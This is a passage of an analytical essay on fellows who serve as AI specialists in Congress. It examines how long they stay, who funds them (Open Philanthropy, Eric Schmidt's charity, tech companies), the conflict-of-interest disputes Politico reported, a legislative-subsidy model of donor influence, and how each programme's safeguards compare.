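Kevin Kosar told Bordelon that if fellows leave within a year or two, it is almost impossible for lawmakers to build up the expertise that AI and other complex subjects require.

TechCongress's figures largely support this. Almost three-quarters of its fellows do not take permanent jobs in Congress, and early-career fellows spend at most eight and a half months in their host office. The objection holds despite Horizon's 90%, because an alumnus at a think tank adds nothing to a congressional office's institutional memory. The alumnus can still brief aides and testify at hearings, but Congress would again be relying on outsiders for expertise.

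But permanent staff also move on quickly. The Congressional Research Service measured how long aides in House members' offices had been in their current posts each March from 2006 to 2016. The median was 1.2 years for a legislative assistant, 1.7 for a legislative director and 2.8 for a chief of staff. Only 5% of legislative assistants had been in the post for five years or more. A fellow who stays for one year is therefore less unusual than Kosar implies, and one who serves a second Horizon term may stay longer than many of the aides they work with.

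The comparison somewhat understates how long aides stay relative to fellows. The figures cover time in one post up to the day of the count, so most of those aides went on to stay longer. An assistant who becomes a legislative director is counted as new, despite the experience gained in the previous job. The New America report put the average time on Capitol Hill at 3.1 years and found that 43% of staff planned to leave by the end of the current two-year Congress. So the typical aide stays roughly three times as long as a fellow, though still not very long. Fellows can't replace the few veterans who stay for many years, and whose experience is associated with more effective lawmaking.

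Conversions increase the number of former fellows on congressional staff, but more slowly than the total suggests. TechCongress counts all 35 converts as alumni "serving as staffers", which would be true only if none had left since 2016. If they instead stay for the average 3.1 years after conversion, 35 conversions over ten years, or three or four a year, would give Congress about 11 former fellows at any one time. If they stayed twice as long, it would have about 22.

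Eleven people are too few to advise 535 members of Congress, but they would make up a large share of its technologists if Moore's estimate was even roughly right. They start their permanent jobs with most of a year's experience, in offices that have already seen them work. An aide to Sen. Ron Wyden told Bordelon that, given tight budgets, fellowships are an "essential pathway for offices to recruit and train" mid-career specialists. The aide said more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships.

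Kosar's objection is therefore right about most individual placements but too strong as a judgement on the programmes. An office whose fellow leaves in October may have little left by the following year beyond some memos and a few contacts. But a steady minority of fellows stay in Congress, and others take their knowledge to agencies, where the finalist study gives some reason to expect a lasting effect. For Congress to build expertise faster, more offices must hire their fellows or the fellows they hire must stay longer. Both depend mainly on budgets that TechCongress and Horizon do not control.

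## The 2023 dispute over who pays for AI fellows

TechCongress and Horizon pay their fellows with donors' money, so questions about the donors extend to the fellows. Politico raised such questions about White House staff in 2022 and about AI fellows in Congress in 2023.

### The Schmidt precedent

In March 2022 Politico's Alex Thompson reported that the charity arm of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The office had also tried to get Schmidt's organisation to pay other staff, which alarmed the office's general counsel at the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*). *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) noted that one of the two employees was Marc Aidinoff, who had since become the office's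 chief of staff.

The money went through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit. Schmidt Futures was legally a company, so it could not lend staff itself under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. By December 2022, Thompson had counted more than two dozen Biden administration officials whose salaries Schmidt had helped fund this way.

Sen. Chuck Grassley of Iowa opened an inquiry the next month. In a letter to the science office, Grassley (2023) asked for a list of everyone working there under the Act, the agreements that covered them, and all the office's communications with the federation and Schmidt Futures. Grassley was concerned because Schmidt had reportedly invested in several AI companies, including a defence contractor, that could gain financially from federal technology policy.

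The letter also cited an email that Politico had obtained. In August 2021 a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join the science office as a fellow of the federation. Six weeks into the fellowship, Aidinoff became the office's acting chief of staff. Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* that Congress had passed the Act to bring in outside experts, often at no cost to taxpayers. Schmidt Futures was only one of more than twenty backers of the federation's project. But the email connects a particular donor to a particular official, which is stronger evidence than Politico later published about any Horizon fellow.

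House Republicans took up the story within a day, posting *Biden’s Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022) under the label "Biden's Culture Crisis".

### Open Philanthropy's money

Brendan Bordelon's first article on AI fellows, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 13 October 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen of them through Horizon. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out rationally how to do the most good. Many of them consider the danger of catastrophe from advanced AI a top priority.

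Several of the fellows worked in offices central to AI legislation. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI, Sens. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks such as RAND.

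Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first class. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the exact amount, $2,869,940, and dates the award to January 2022. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not tell Bordelon how much the foundation had spent on the fellows since then, saying the number was in flux. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

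Tax filings have since made Horizon's funding clearer. Horizon took in $11,937,990 in 2022, according to the nonprofit database Civic Intelligence. Grantable lists a gift of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, another foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, and one of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The two gifts add up to exactly Horizon's 2022 revenue, so Horizon depended on the couple's money more heavily than Bordelon's figure suggested. The Good Ventures gift alone could have covered all of Horizon's spending through the end of 2024.

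Open Philanthropy's role in choosing the fellows is less clear. Levine said that Horizon's team had started the programme as consultants to the foundation, and that even then the foundation played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. But in its 2022 call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the foundation wrote that outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications". It also wrote that a second term would need agreement from the foundation, the fellow and the host.

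Both accounts could be true if "us" meant the consultants. Horizon's 2022 tax return supports Levine's account because it lists screening applications among Horizon's own activities. Formally, though, Open Philanthropy could still refuse to renew a fellowship.

Bordelon also found a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, the foundation wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023 this wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

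Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. The document is consistent with this, since someone can be interested in a risk and conclude that it is small. But people who apply to a programme that advertises an interest in catastrophic risk are probably more worried about it than other AI experts, so a class of fellows could lean towards the funder's view even if no selector asked about applicants' beliefs.

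### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where the funder might gain. Stretton described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", a description based on links between Open Philanthropy and two leading AI companies.

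| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016. | Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021. |
| Boards | Adam D'Angelo was a director of both OpenAI and Asana. | Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy programme, was one of its four directors. |
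| Personal ties | None reported | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. |

Few of these links gave Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz a way to profit from AI policy. Levine said that the money given to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Altman's investment in Asana gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz's own investment in Anthropic is the clear exception. He told Bordelon that any returns would go back into philanthropy, so he would not gain personally, but the foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

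Horizon had its own links to OpenAI. Zwetsloot had worked there as a contractor for a few months, and in 2022 Helen Toner sat on both OpenAI's board and Horizon's three-person board. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people who leave large AI companies don't necessarily support them and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

Stretton's description of Horizon as the AI industry is therefore misleading. A foundation paid for the fellows, and its main aim was to reduce the dangers of AI. Stretton's rule would apply to Horizon anyway, because it covers policy interests as well as financial ones, and Open Philanthropy had been trying for years to interest Washington in catastrophic risk. But the rule would stop most fellowships of this kind, because few donors pay for AI fellows without caring what happens to AI policy.

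Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Bordelon reported nothing that contradicts this account of Horizon's conduct, but the account does not explain why Open Philanthropy considered the fellowship worth nearly $15 million in 2022. The foundation had partly explained its reasons in its call for applicants, where it wrote that US policy would shape the effects of AI and biotechnology and that managing their long-term effects was among its top priorities.

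### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought using Horizon to pay the fellows looked like an attempt to hide who was funding them. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying foreign policy experts in Congress through an apparently independent foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said lawmakers might adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest.

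Open Philanthropy made the programme public, advertising for applicants under its own name and listing the fellows and their host organisations on its grant page. A biography on Horizon's website included the Blumenthal fellow's earlier job at OpenAI. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", which is an overstatement.

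Skaggs's request for full disclosure is easier to defend than the suggestion of a cover-up. A lobbyist or constituent who meets a "Horizon fellow" learns nothing from the name about Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Even the Senate's official reports may name only Horizon. Levine and Zwetsloot also declined to give figures that later appeared in public tax records. A sponsor could easily meet most of Skaggs's objection by listing its major donors and the amounts each year.

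### Attention to present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would steer Congress away from harms that AI was already causing, including bias, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concerns about catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has little patience for technology and might pass only one major AI law before moving on.

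If Venkatasubramanian is right about Congress's patience, the time it spends on one kind of risk leaves less time for others. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, rejected this, saying that analysts could study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. His answer is reasonable for think tanks, which can hire more researchers, but less reasonable for a senator with one technology aide.

Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle that fellows' subjects included technology infrastructure in Africa and checking AI tools for fairness. Neither said how many fellows worked on each subject.

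The charge that AI extinction risk is science fiction has become harder to defend. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning about the pace of AI development, and a Politico poll had found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Raji's concern about priorities applies even if catastrophe is possible, because Congress could take extinction seriously and still neglect people who are denied a loan by a faulty algorithm.

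### Licensing and large companies

Blumenthal and Sen. Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with such a system, and that experts paid by Open Philanthropy might therefore help entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, which critics saw as a way to keep out competitors.

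Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs only on companies that were already rich, and would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Whether this is right depends on where the law sets the threshold. If the threshold were high, a small company with a modest product would not need a licence. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually cross it, with less money and fewer lawyers than OpenAI, and this is the kind of competitor a large company would most like to slow down.

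The two companies disagreed with each other about licensing. In June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". If Open Philanthropy's fellows promoted licensing to benefit Anthropic, they did so even though Clark had publicly opposed it.

Bordelon's strongest evidence of lobbying for licences involved Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, rather than a fellow. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said about 40 congressional aides from both parties had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month for research on advanced AI. Hiday said that the proposal was confidential only because it was unfinished, and that donors had no influence on RAND's recommendations.

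The email shows that someone at an organisation with Open Philanthropy funding pressed Congress for a specific policy. The article does not connect Alstott's proposal to a Horizon fellow, although Horizon had placed fellows at RAND.

### Company money at AAAS

In December 2023 Bordelon reported on a programme with more direct ties to the industry, a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows created by AAAS. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money, roughly the cost of two fellows. Foundations, other nonprofits and individuals provided the rest.

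The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that Congress was about to legislate on AI and that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024. Mundie then asked friends at technology companies for money and contributed a small amount himself. AAAS had the new group of fellows in place by October.

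Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six. The other four went to the Senate Banking Committee and to Sens. Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Two of the six had worked for large technology companies.

Stretton said that most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison suits this programme better than it suited Horizon, because the five companies sold AI products and would have to obey whatever Congress passed. Mundie saw their involvement as an advantage because he thought good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology. But lawmakers can talk to a company's engineers without letting the company help pay the lawmakers' staff.

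AAAS, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Mundie described the project as a personal initiative that none of the companies had suggested. OpenAI confirmed that Mundie had not acted for it, and Microsoft declined to comment. A spokesperson for Sen. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said the senator would always stand up to special interests.

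Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, pointed out that technology companies have long used their money to tilt policy in their favour. Experts like West feared that company money would lead Congress to neglect rules against biased and inaccurate AI. In October, Raji had feared that a philanthropy worried about extinction would have much the same effect.

The work of one of the six, Kelly's fellow Kiri Wagstaff, is on record. She worked on the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which dealt with present harms of the kind Raji wanted Congress to address and would have cost the AI companies almost nothing. A critic could say Wagstaff was avoiding rules that would hurt the sponsors, but Kelly chose the idea.

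Horizon contributed $150,000 to the AAAS group, which Zwetsloot said came from "leftover general funds". In October, Zwetsloot and Levine had pointed to AAAS and TechCongress as other organisations that fund technology fellows in Congress. Horizon has given money to both, including $240,000 to TechCongress, according to the grants database Impala. Horizon's largest listed grant, $544,000, went to the Federation of American Scientists, the nonprofit in the Schmidt case. These grants link the programmes financially, and some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money has probably reached fellows who have no formal connection to Horizon.

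TechCongress had started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it now refused corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Moore argued that fellows who understand technology can better resist special interests.

The most visible corporate sponsorship was at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which described two technology fellows as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought this was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. Both companies said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices.

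### What the reporting established

Bordelon documented who paid, where the fellows worked, and how the funders were connected to AI companies. No one has seriously disputed these facts, and the tax records add evidence of who paid. The further claim that fellows changed policy to suit their funders was an inference.

Bordelon wrote that Horizon fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. The evidence was Open Philanthropy's own page, which listed drafting legislation among the things congressional fellows would do, and photographs of at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. The photographs show that Heinrich's and Rounds's offices trusted their fellows enough to bring them to an important meeting, but not what advice the fellows gave or whether anyone took it.

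Some host offices gave more specific answers than others. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and the fellow always worked under senior aides. The House Science Committee also said its fellow worked under policy staff and advanced the committee's own priorities. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and was helping with the senator's work on a biotechnology commission. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

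If the specific answers are accurate, at least two of the fellows on Bordelon's list had only a limited role in AI regulation. Influence would be easiest to suspect in Blumenthal's case, which is also the one the public knows least about.

The concentration of fellows around Schumer's lieutenants is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would appear even if Horizon had no policy aims. Senators who lead on AI and fellows who care about it have the most reason to choose each other. To show that a fellow changed policy for a funder, a reporter would need evidence that the fellow's advice moved the office's position in the direction the funder wanted. Bordelon offered no example, but congressional offices draft in private, so this kind of influence could easily leave no public trace.

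### How the money changed

Horizon continued to grow after the articles, and its recorded funders changed. Its revenue was $13.1 million in 2024. The largest grants Grantable lists for that year are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both mainly manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which individuals recommend gifts to charities. Tax records name the organisation that manages the account, but usually not the person who recommended the gift.

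This makes Skaggs's question harder to answer than it was in 2023. Horizon has told the Washington Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum, and they may, but the public can't tell who provided most of the 2024 money or whether Moskovitz and Tuna were among them. The donors named on the list gave much less, and include the Packard Foundation ($75,000) and the US branch of Giving What We Can, an early effective altruism organisation (about $105,000).

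Horizon has become less vulnerable to pressure from any one donor. It ended 2024 with about $20 million in assets after spending $5.2 million that year, so it could have kept spending at that rate for nearly four years without another gift. AAAS still had a group of AI specialists in Congress in 2025–26.

### The charge moves to the right

In late 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, revived the story. Critics in 2023 had worried that Horizon's fellows would help AI companies, but the Examiner suggested that they were helping effective altruists, many of whom support controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It cited the GAIN AI Act, which Sen. Jim Banks introduced after hosting a fellow, and two profiles on Horizon's website. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau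 that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

The Examiner reprinted Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry, though export controls restrict the sales of Nvidia, one of the industry's largest companies.

The profiles are better evidence of fellows' work than anything in the 2023 articles, because Horizon published them itself. But many national security conservatives favour export controls for their own reasons, as the Examiner acknowledged, so a fellow may have been carrying out a policy the office already supported. A source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, so it is hard to describe the programme as partisan.

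Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joined the attacks on effective altruism in September 2026, accusing the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Nolan and Forlini interpreted the campaign as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it could lead to legislation.

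These officials were attacking effective altruism, but their criticism could easily extend to Horizon because of who funded its start. A Pentagon office could be unwilling to risk hosting a Horizon fellow, even one who has never had anything to do with the movement. Any effect on agency placements should become visible in April and May 2027, when Horizon matches its next class with hosts.

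## How a funder could shape policy through fellows, and what limits it

The 2023 reporting found no case of a donor telling a fellow what to do, but a donor might never need to give instructions to influence policy. Funding can affect who becomes a fellow, what the training covers, which offices get free help, what fellows work on there and which employers they hope to impress. Each of these would leave different evidence, most of it in private files.

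### Who applies and what they learn

A funder's reputation can affect who applies to a fellowship. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board listed the Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2026 fellowship under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon also recruits through channels less tied to the movement, such as university careers offices, so one listing is weak evidence about the overall mix of applicants.

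TechCongress says in an undated statement on a job board that it avoids candidates with narrow interests, policy objectives or agendas. That should keep out single-issue campaigners of every kind. But selectors have to decide when long experience with one risk becomes an agenda, and reasonable selectors could disagree.

A confidential survey asking applicants, finalists and fellows the same questions about AI policy would settle much of this. If fellows' answers differed from finalists', the selectors would be the likely cause, while a difference between applicants and AI experts in general would more likely come from recruitment. Neither programme appears to have published such a survey.

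Training could influence fellows too. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, its course for the 2026 class included "AI and biosecurity policy debates", and the final weekend introduced fellows to dozens of experts. Whoever plans such a course decides which debates it covers and who argues each side. The introductions may matter more than the lectures, because a fellow who later has an urgent question will probably call someone they met during the course.

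TechCongress's orientation concentrates on procedure, so a donor's opinions have little bearing on it. For either programme, the reading lists and speakers' names would show what range of views a class heard. Asking fellows the same policy questions before and after training would show whether it changed their minds. The outlines the programmes publish are too general to show either.

### A free aide as a legislative subsidy

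Even if selection and training had no effect on fellows' opinions, a donor could change what Congress does just by paying for their labour. Research on lobbying provides the best explanation of how.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, tried to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is strange if lobbying is meant to buy votes or change minds. The evidence for vote buying was also mixed, and the prices were implausibly low. By one estimate they cite, farm groups won votes on a 1985 bill for only $180 in extra campaign contributions.

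Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly give their allies a legislative subsidy: free labour, information or drafting that helps legislators do more towards goals they already hold. In their model, an office divides a limited amount of effort between one issue (here, AI) and everything else. The member's preferences determine the split and stay the same throughout. The lobbyist only adds effort on AI.

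How much outside help adds to an office's AI work depends on the terms of the help. An office receives a "simple grant" whatever it does, so it can move some of its own people off AI. If *a* is the share of effort the office already gives to AI, an hour of outside help adds about *a* hours to its AI work. For example, if three of a committee's ten aides work on AI and it gets a free eleventh person, it will want 3.3 people on AI. AI work then gains 0.3 of a person, and the other 0.7 goes to other subjects.

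A "matching grant" grows with the effort the office itself puts in. In Hall and Deardorff's example, a member likes a lobbyist's idea for an amendment and tells an aide to drop other work and help develop it. Each hour staff spend on AI achieves more, so the office has a reason to shift effort towards AI. An hour of such help adds about *a* + σ(1 − *a*) hours of AI work, where σ measures how readily the member trades progress on one subject for progress on another.

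For the imaginary committee, each hour of help adds 0.65 hours of work on the subject if σ is 0.5 and 1.35 hours if σ is 1.5. In the second case, the committee also does 0.35 hours less work on other subjects. These figures assume that the amount of help is small and that an hour of work is equally productive on every subject.

A fellow combines features of the two kinds of grant. The office pays no salary and can use the fellow as it likes. In a personal office, where one fellow may cover many subjects, much of the fellow's time can go to subjects other than AI. But a fellow's AI work also requires effort from the office, because senior aides have to supervise it and only a member can introduce a bill.

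The formulas understate the effect on a small office that does little on AI. If seven aides together spend half of one person's time on AI, and a fellow joins to work only on AI, the office's work on AI at least doubles, even if the aides move all of that time to other subjects.

When Bordelon asked about Horizon's fellow in 2023, Sen. Martin Heinrich's spokesperson replied that the senator decided policy. That is probably true, and it addresses the concern that a fellow might overrule or mislead a senator, but not the concern about subsidy. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the legislator also makes every decision and never changes their mind, yet still does more on the subsidised issue.

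Hall and Deardorff conclude that money can distort representation even when no representative does anything wrong. The member is grateful for help with a cause they believe in, but the office does less on some item far down its list, and neither the member nor the aides may know which one. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias's summary of a similar argument by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig argues that legislators come to Washington caring about several things and drift towards those for which moneyed interests offer help. A senator might care equally about AI catastrophe and biased lending algorithms but get a free specialist in only one.

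Defenders of the fellowships can accept most of this, since the fellowships are meant to help Congress do more competent work on technology. Hall and Deardorff also acknowledge that subsidies can help members serve constituents they would otherwise neglect. But they doubt that the help is balanced across interest groups, because the groups with the most money can provide the most help, and businesses dominate federal lobbying. A fellow paid by a foundation may therefore offset some of the companies' advantage while also favoring the foundation's priorities.

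### Which offices get help and what fellows do there

In the model, lobbyists choose to help their strongest allies and, among those, the members who get the most done, such as committee leaders. Horizon's fellows choose their own hosts, but the pattern can be much the same, because an AI specialist naturally wants an office where AI is a priority. Horizon still has some influence over the choice through the introductions it makes.

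Public lists contain only the final matches between fellows and offices. To find out whether a sponsor steers its fellows, a researcher would also need to know which offices asked for a fellow, which of those the sponsor introduced to fellows, and which offers the fellows turned down. If offices that shared the donors' views regularly got introductions ahead of others that had asked first, that would suggest steering.

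Fellows in congressional offices affect policy mainly through what they put in front of a member of Congress. Sen. Mark Kelly picked an AI bill from a list that his fellow, Kiri Wagstaff, had drawn up. Another specialist would have given him a different list to choose from. This kind of influence doesn't have to be intentional, and ordinary staff, whose salaries no donor pays, have it too.

The effect may be larger in oversight than in legislation. Hall and Miler applied the subsidy theory to members' attempts to influence agencies, which take a lot of effort and which members have little incentive to make. An office is likely to leave this work undone unless someone offers to help. Letters to agencies are among the most common things fellows write.

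Part of a fellow's effect on an office would be easy to measure, because TechCongress publishes the names and offices of its fellows. A researcher could count each office's AI bills, letters and hearing questions before, during and after a placement, and compare the trend with that in similar offices without a fellow. A rise that ended when the fellow left would be good evidence that the fellowship had subsidized the office's AI work. No such study appears to exist.

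It would be harder to show that the content of the work favoured a donor. That would require drafts and internal memos, which the Freedom of Information Act does not oblige Congress to release. The Act covers federal agencies, but they can often withhold drafts, so an agency fellow's advice is a little more likely to become public than a congressional fellow's.

### The next job

A fellow who hopes to join a think tank that depends on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has a reason not to attack the foundation's priorities, and one who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to soften any criticism of the company, even if neither has promised anything. Permanent aides face the same temptation, and many expect to move to the private sector, but a fellow knows from the first day that the job will end within a year or two.

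A first step would be to record where every fellow went after the fellowship and compare that with what they had worked on. The programmes' totals are too coarse for this. TechCongress has estimated that about a third of its fellows stay in government, but in an undated statement it said that over two-thirds stay in the public sector. The number who leave for companies could be large or small, depending on which figure is right.

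Career records would still be ambiguous. Someone who worked on chip export controls in Congress and then joined a think tank that supports the controls may have held the same view all along. It would be much more suspicious if a fellow's advice changed soon after an employer approached them about a job, but probably only colleagues would notice.

Horizon can also fund a former fellow's next career step. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, its separate Career Accelerator offered to cover up to $50,000 in career expenses in 2025, but not lobbying or campaign work. Even with that exclusion, a former fellow who wants a grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who award it.

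### Safeguards compared

The programmes differ most in whose money they accept. FundsforNGOs, a site for grant seekers, reported in June 2026 that Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. TechCongress also says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget. AAAS has accepted company money, including for its 2023 group of AI fellows.

| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS | Company-sponsored fellowships |
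|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate money | Refuses it | Says it refuses it, along with government money | Took about 35% of the cost of its 2023 AI group from five companies | The company pays |
| Limit on any one funder | 20% of the budget | No known limit | No known limit | Usually none, since one company is the sponsor |
| Who controls placement | Fellow and office agree; funders have no say | Fellow and host agree | Fellow and office agree; AAAS said the companies had no say | Varies; Google and Facebook said they had no say over the fellows they sponsored through a foundation |
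| Who supervises | Host office | Host office | Host office | Host office |
| Conflicts and recusal | Fellows declare that they have no conflict, including through a partner's finances | A conflict-of-interest policy covers the selection of applicants | House and Senate rules apply | House and Senate rules bar work that benefits the sponsor |
| Disclosure of donors | Names some supporters | Large recent gifts came through intermediaries | Companies were named in the press | The sponsor's name is usually obvious |

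The last two rows show a tradeoff between independence from companies and visible funding. A company-sponsored fellow has the plainest conflict of interest, but everyone in a meeting can see it. Visitors can't easily find out who pays a Horizon fellow's salary, though that fellow has no company to please.

None of these arrangements appears to require a fellow to step aside from an issue because a donor has strong views on it. TechCongress's declaration covers financial interests, and Horizon's policy, which Civic Intelligence quotes from Horizon's 2022 tax return, covers how fellows are chosen rather than their later work. The host's supervision is the main check on bias in what a fellow writes. It works best when the supervisor knows enough about AI to notice what is missing, but offices often take a fellow because nobody there has that knowledge.

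A ban on corporate money also leaves gaps. TechCongress' *Our team* states that the organisation takes no corporate contributions, but thanks the company Quorum for giving fellows access to its legislative software and the law firm Wiley Rein for free legal help. These gifts are small and public. A bigger gap is that wealthy founders can give personally, as Reid Hoffman did when TechCongress began.

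Nonprofits can have a stake in technology policy too. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web's *How to Make an Impact on Tech Policy* (2023) describes work with TechCongress that began in 2022. The foundation promotes a particular way of building the internet, and a rule against corporate money would not stop it from donating.

### What the tax records confirm

TechCongress's 20% limit is hard to check from outside. Impala's *TECHCONGRESS FOUNDATION* puts TechCongress's 2024 operating budget at $2.9 million, so the limit would be about $580,000. Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, lists grants of $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $615,000 from the Ford Foundation, but doesn't date them. Either grant would exceed the limit if TechCongress spent it in a single year, but not if it spread the money evenly over two.

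Many foundation grants last several years. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists one grant of $450,000 over 36 months from 2023 and another of the same amount over 40 months from 2026. The first is $150,000 a year, or about 5% of TechCongress's 2024 budget. TechCongress may well be keeping its promise, and a table of funders and yearly amounts would show whether it is.

Good Ventures provided 99% of Horizon's funding in 2022, far above any such limit. Outsiders can't tell how concentrated Horizon's funding was in 2024, because $11.2 million, or 86% of its revenue, came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, according to Grantable's list. The stated purpose doesn't help identify the original donors, since the National Philanthropic Trust recorded its $7.5 million gift to Horizon under "health". The problem is milder at TechCongress, which has received money from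 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another manager of many donor-advised funds.

Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory assumes that legislators can tell what a group wants, because its testimony, reports and press releases are public. A host office that takes help from the Sierra Club or Nvidia knows whose goals it is advancing, but it can't know this when the money comes from an unnamed person with a donor-advised fund. Horizon probably knows who made its largest gifts, since few people give millions without talking to the recipient first, and it could ask those donors for permission to name them.

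### Industry briefings and trips

An office that turns down a fellow still needs advice, and companies are eager to provide it. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in late May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. They included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

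Four days after the aides returned, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill. It would require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year and bar states from passing new AI rules for three years. The institute's parent, a trade association that had lobbied for a ban on state rules, praised the draft. The trip is more likely to have affected how the aides' offices responded to the bill than what was in it, because four days is too little time to write a draft that long.

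The Innovative Future Collective, the group that has flown aides to California and London, was founded in December 2024. Its trips include visits to Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Anduril. David Moore found that 12 of its 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies. The group's founders run a political fundraising firm that works for Senate Democrats.

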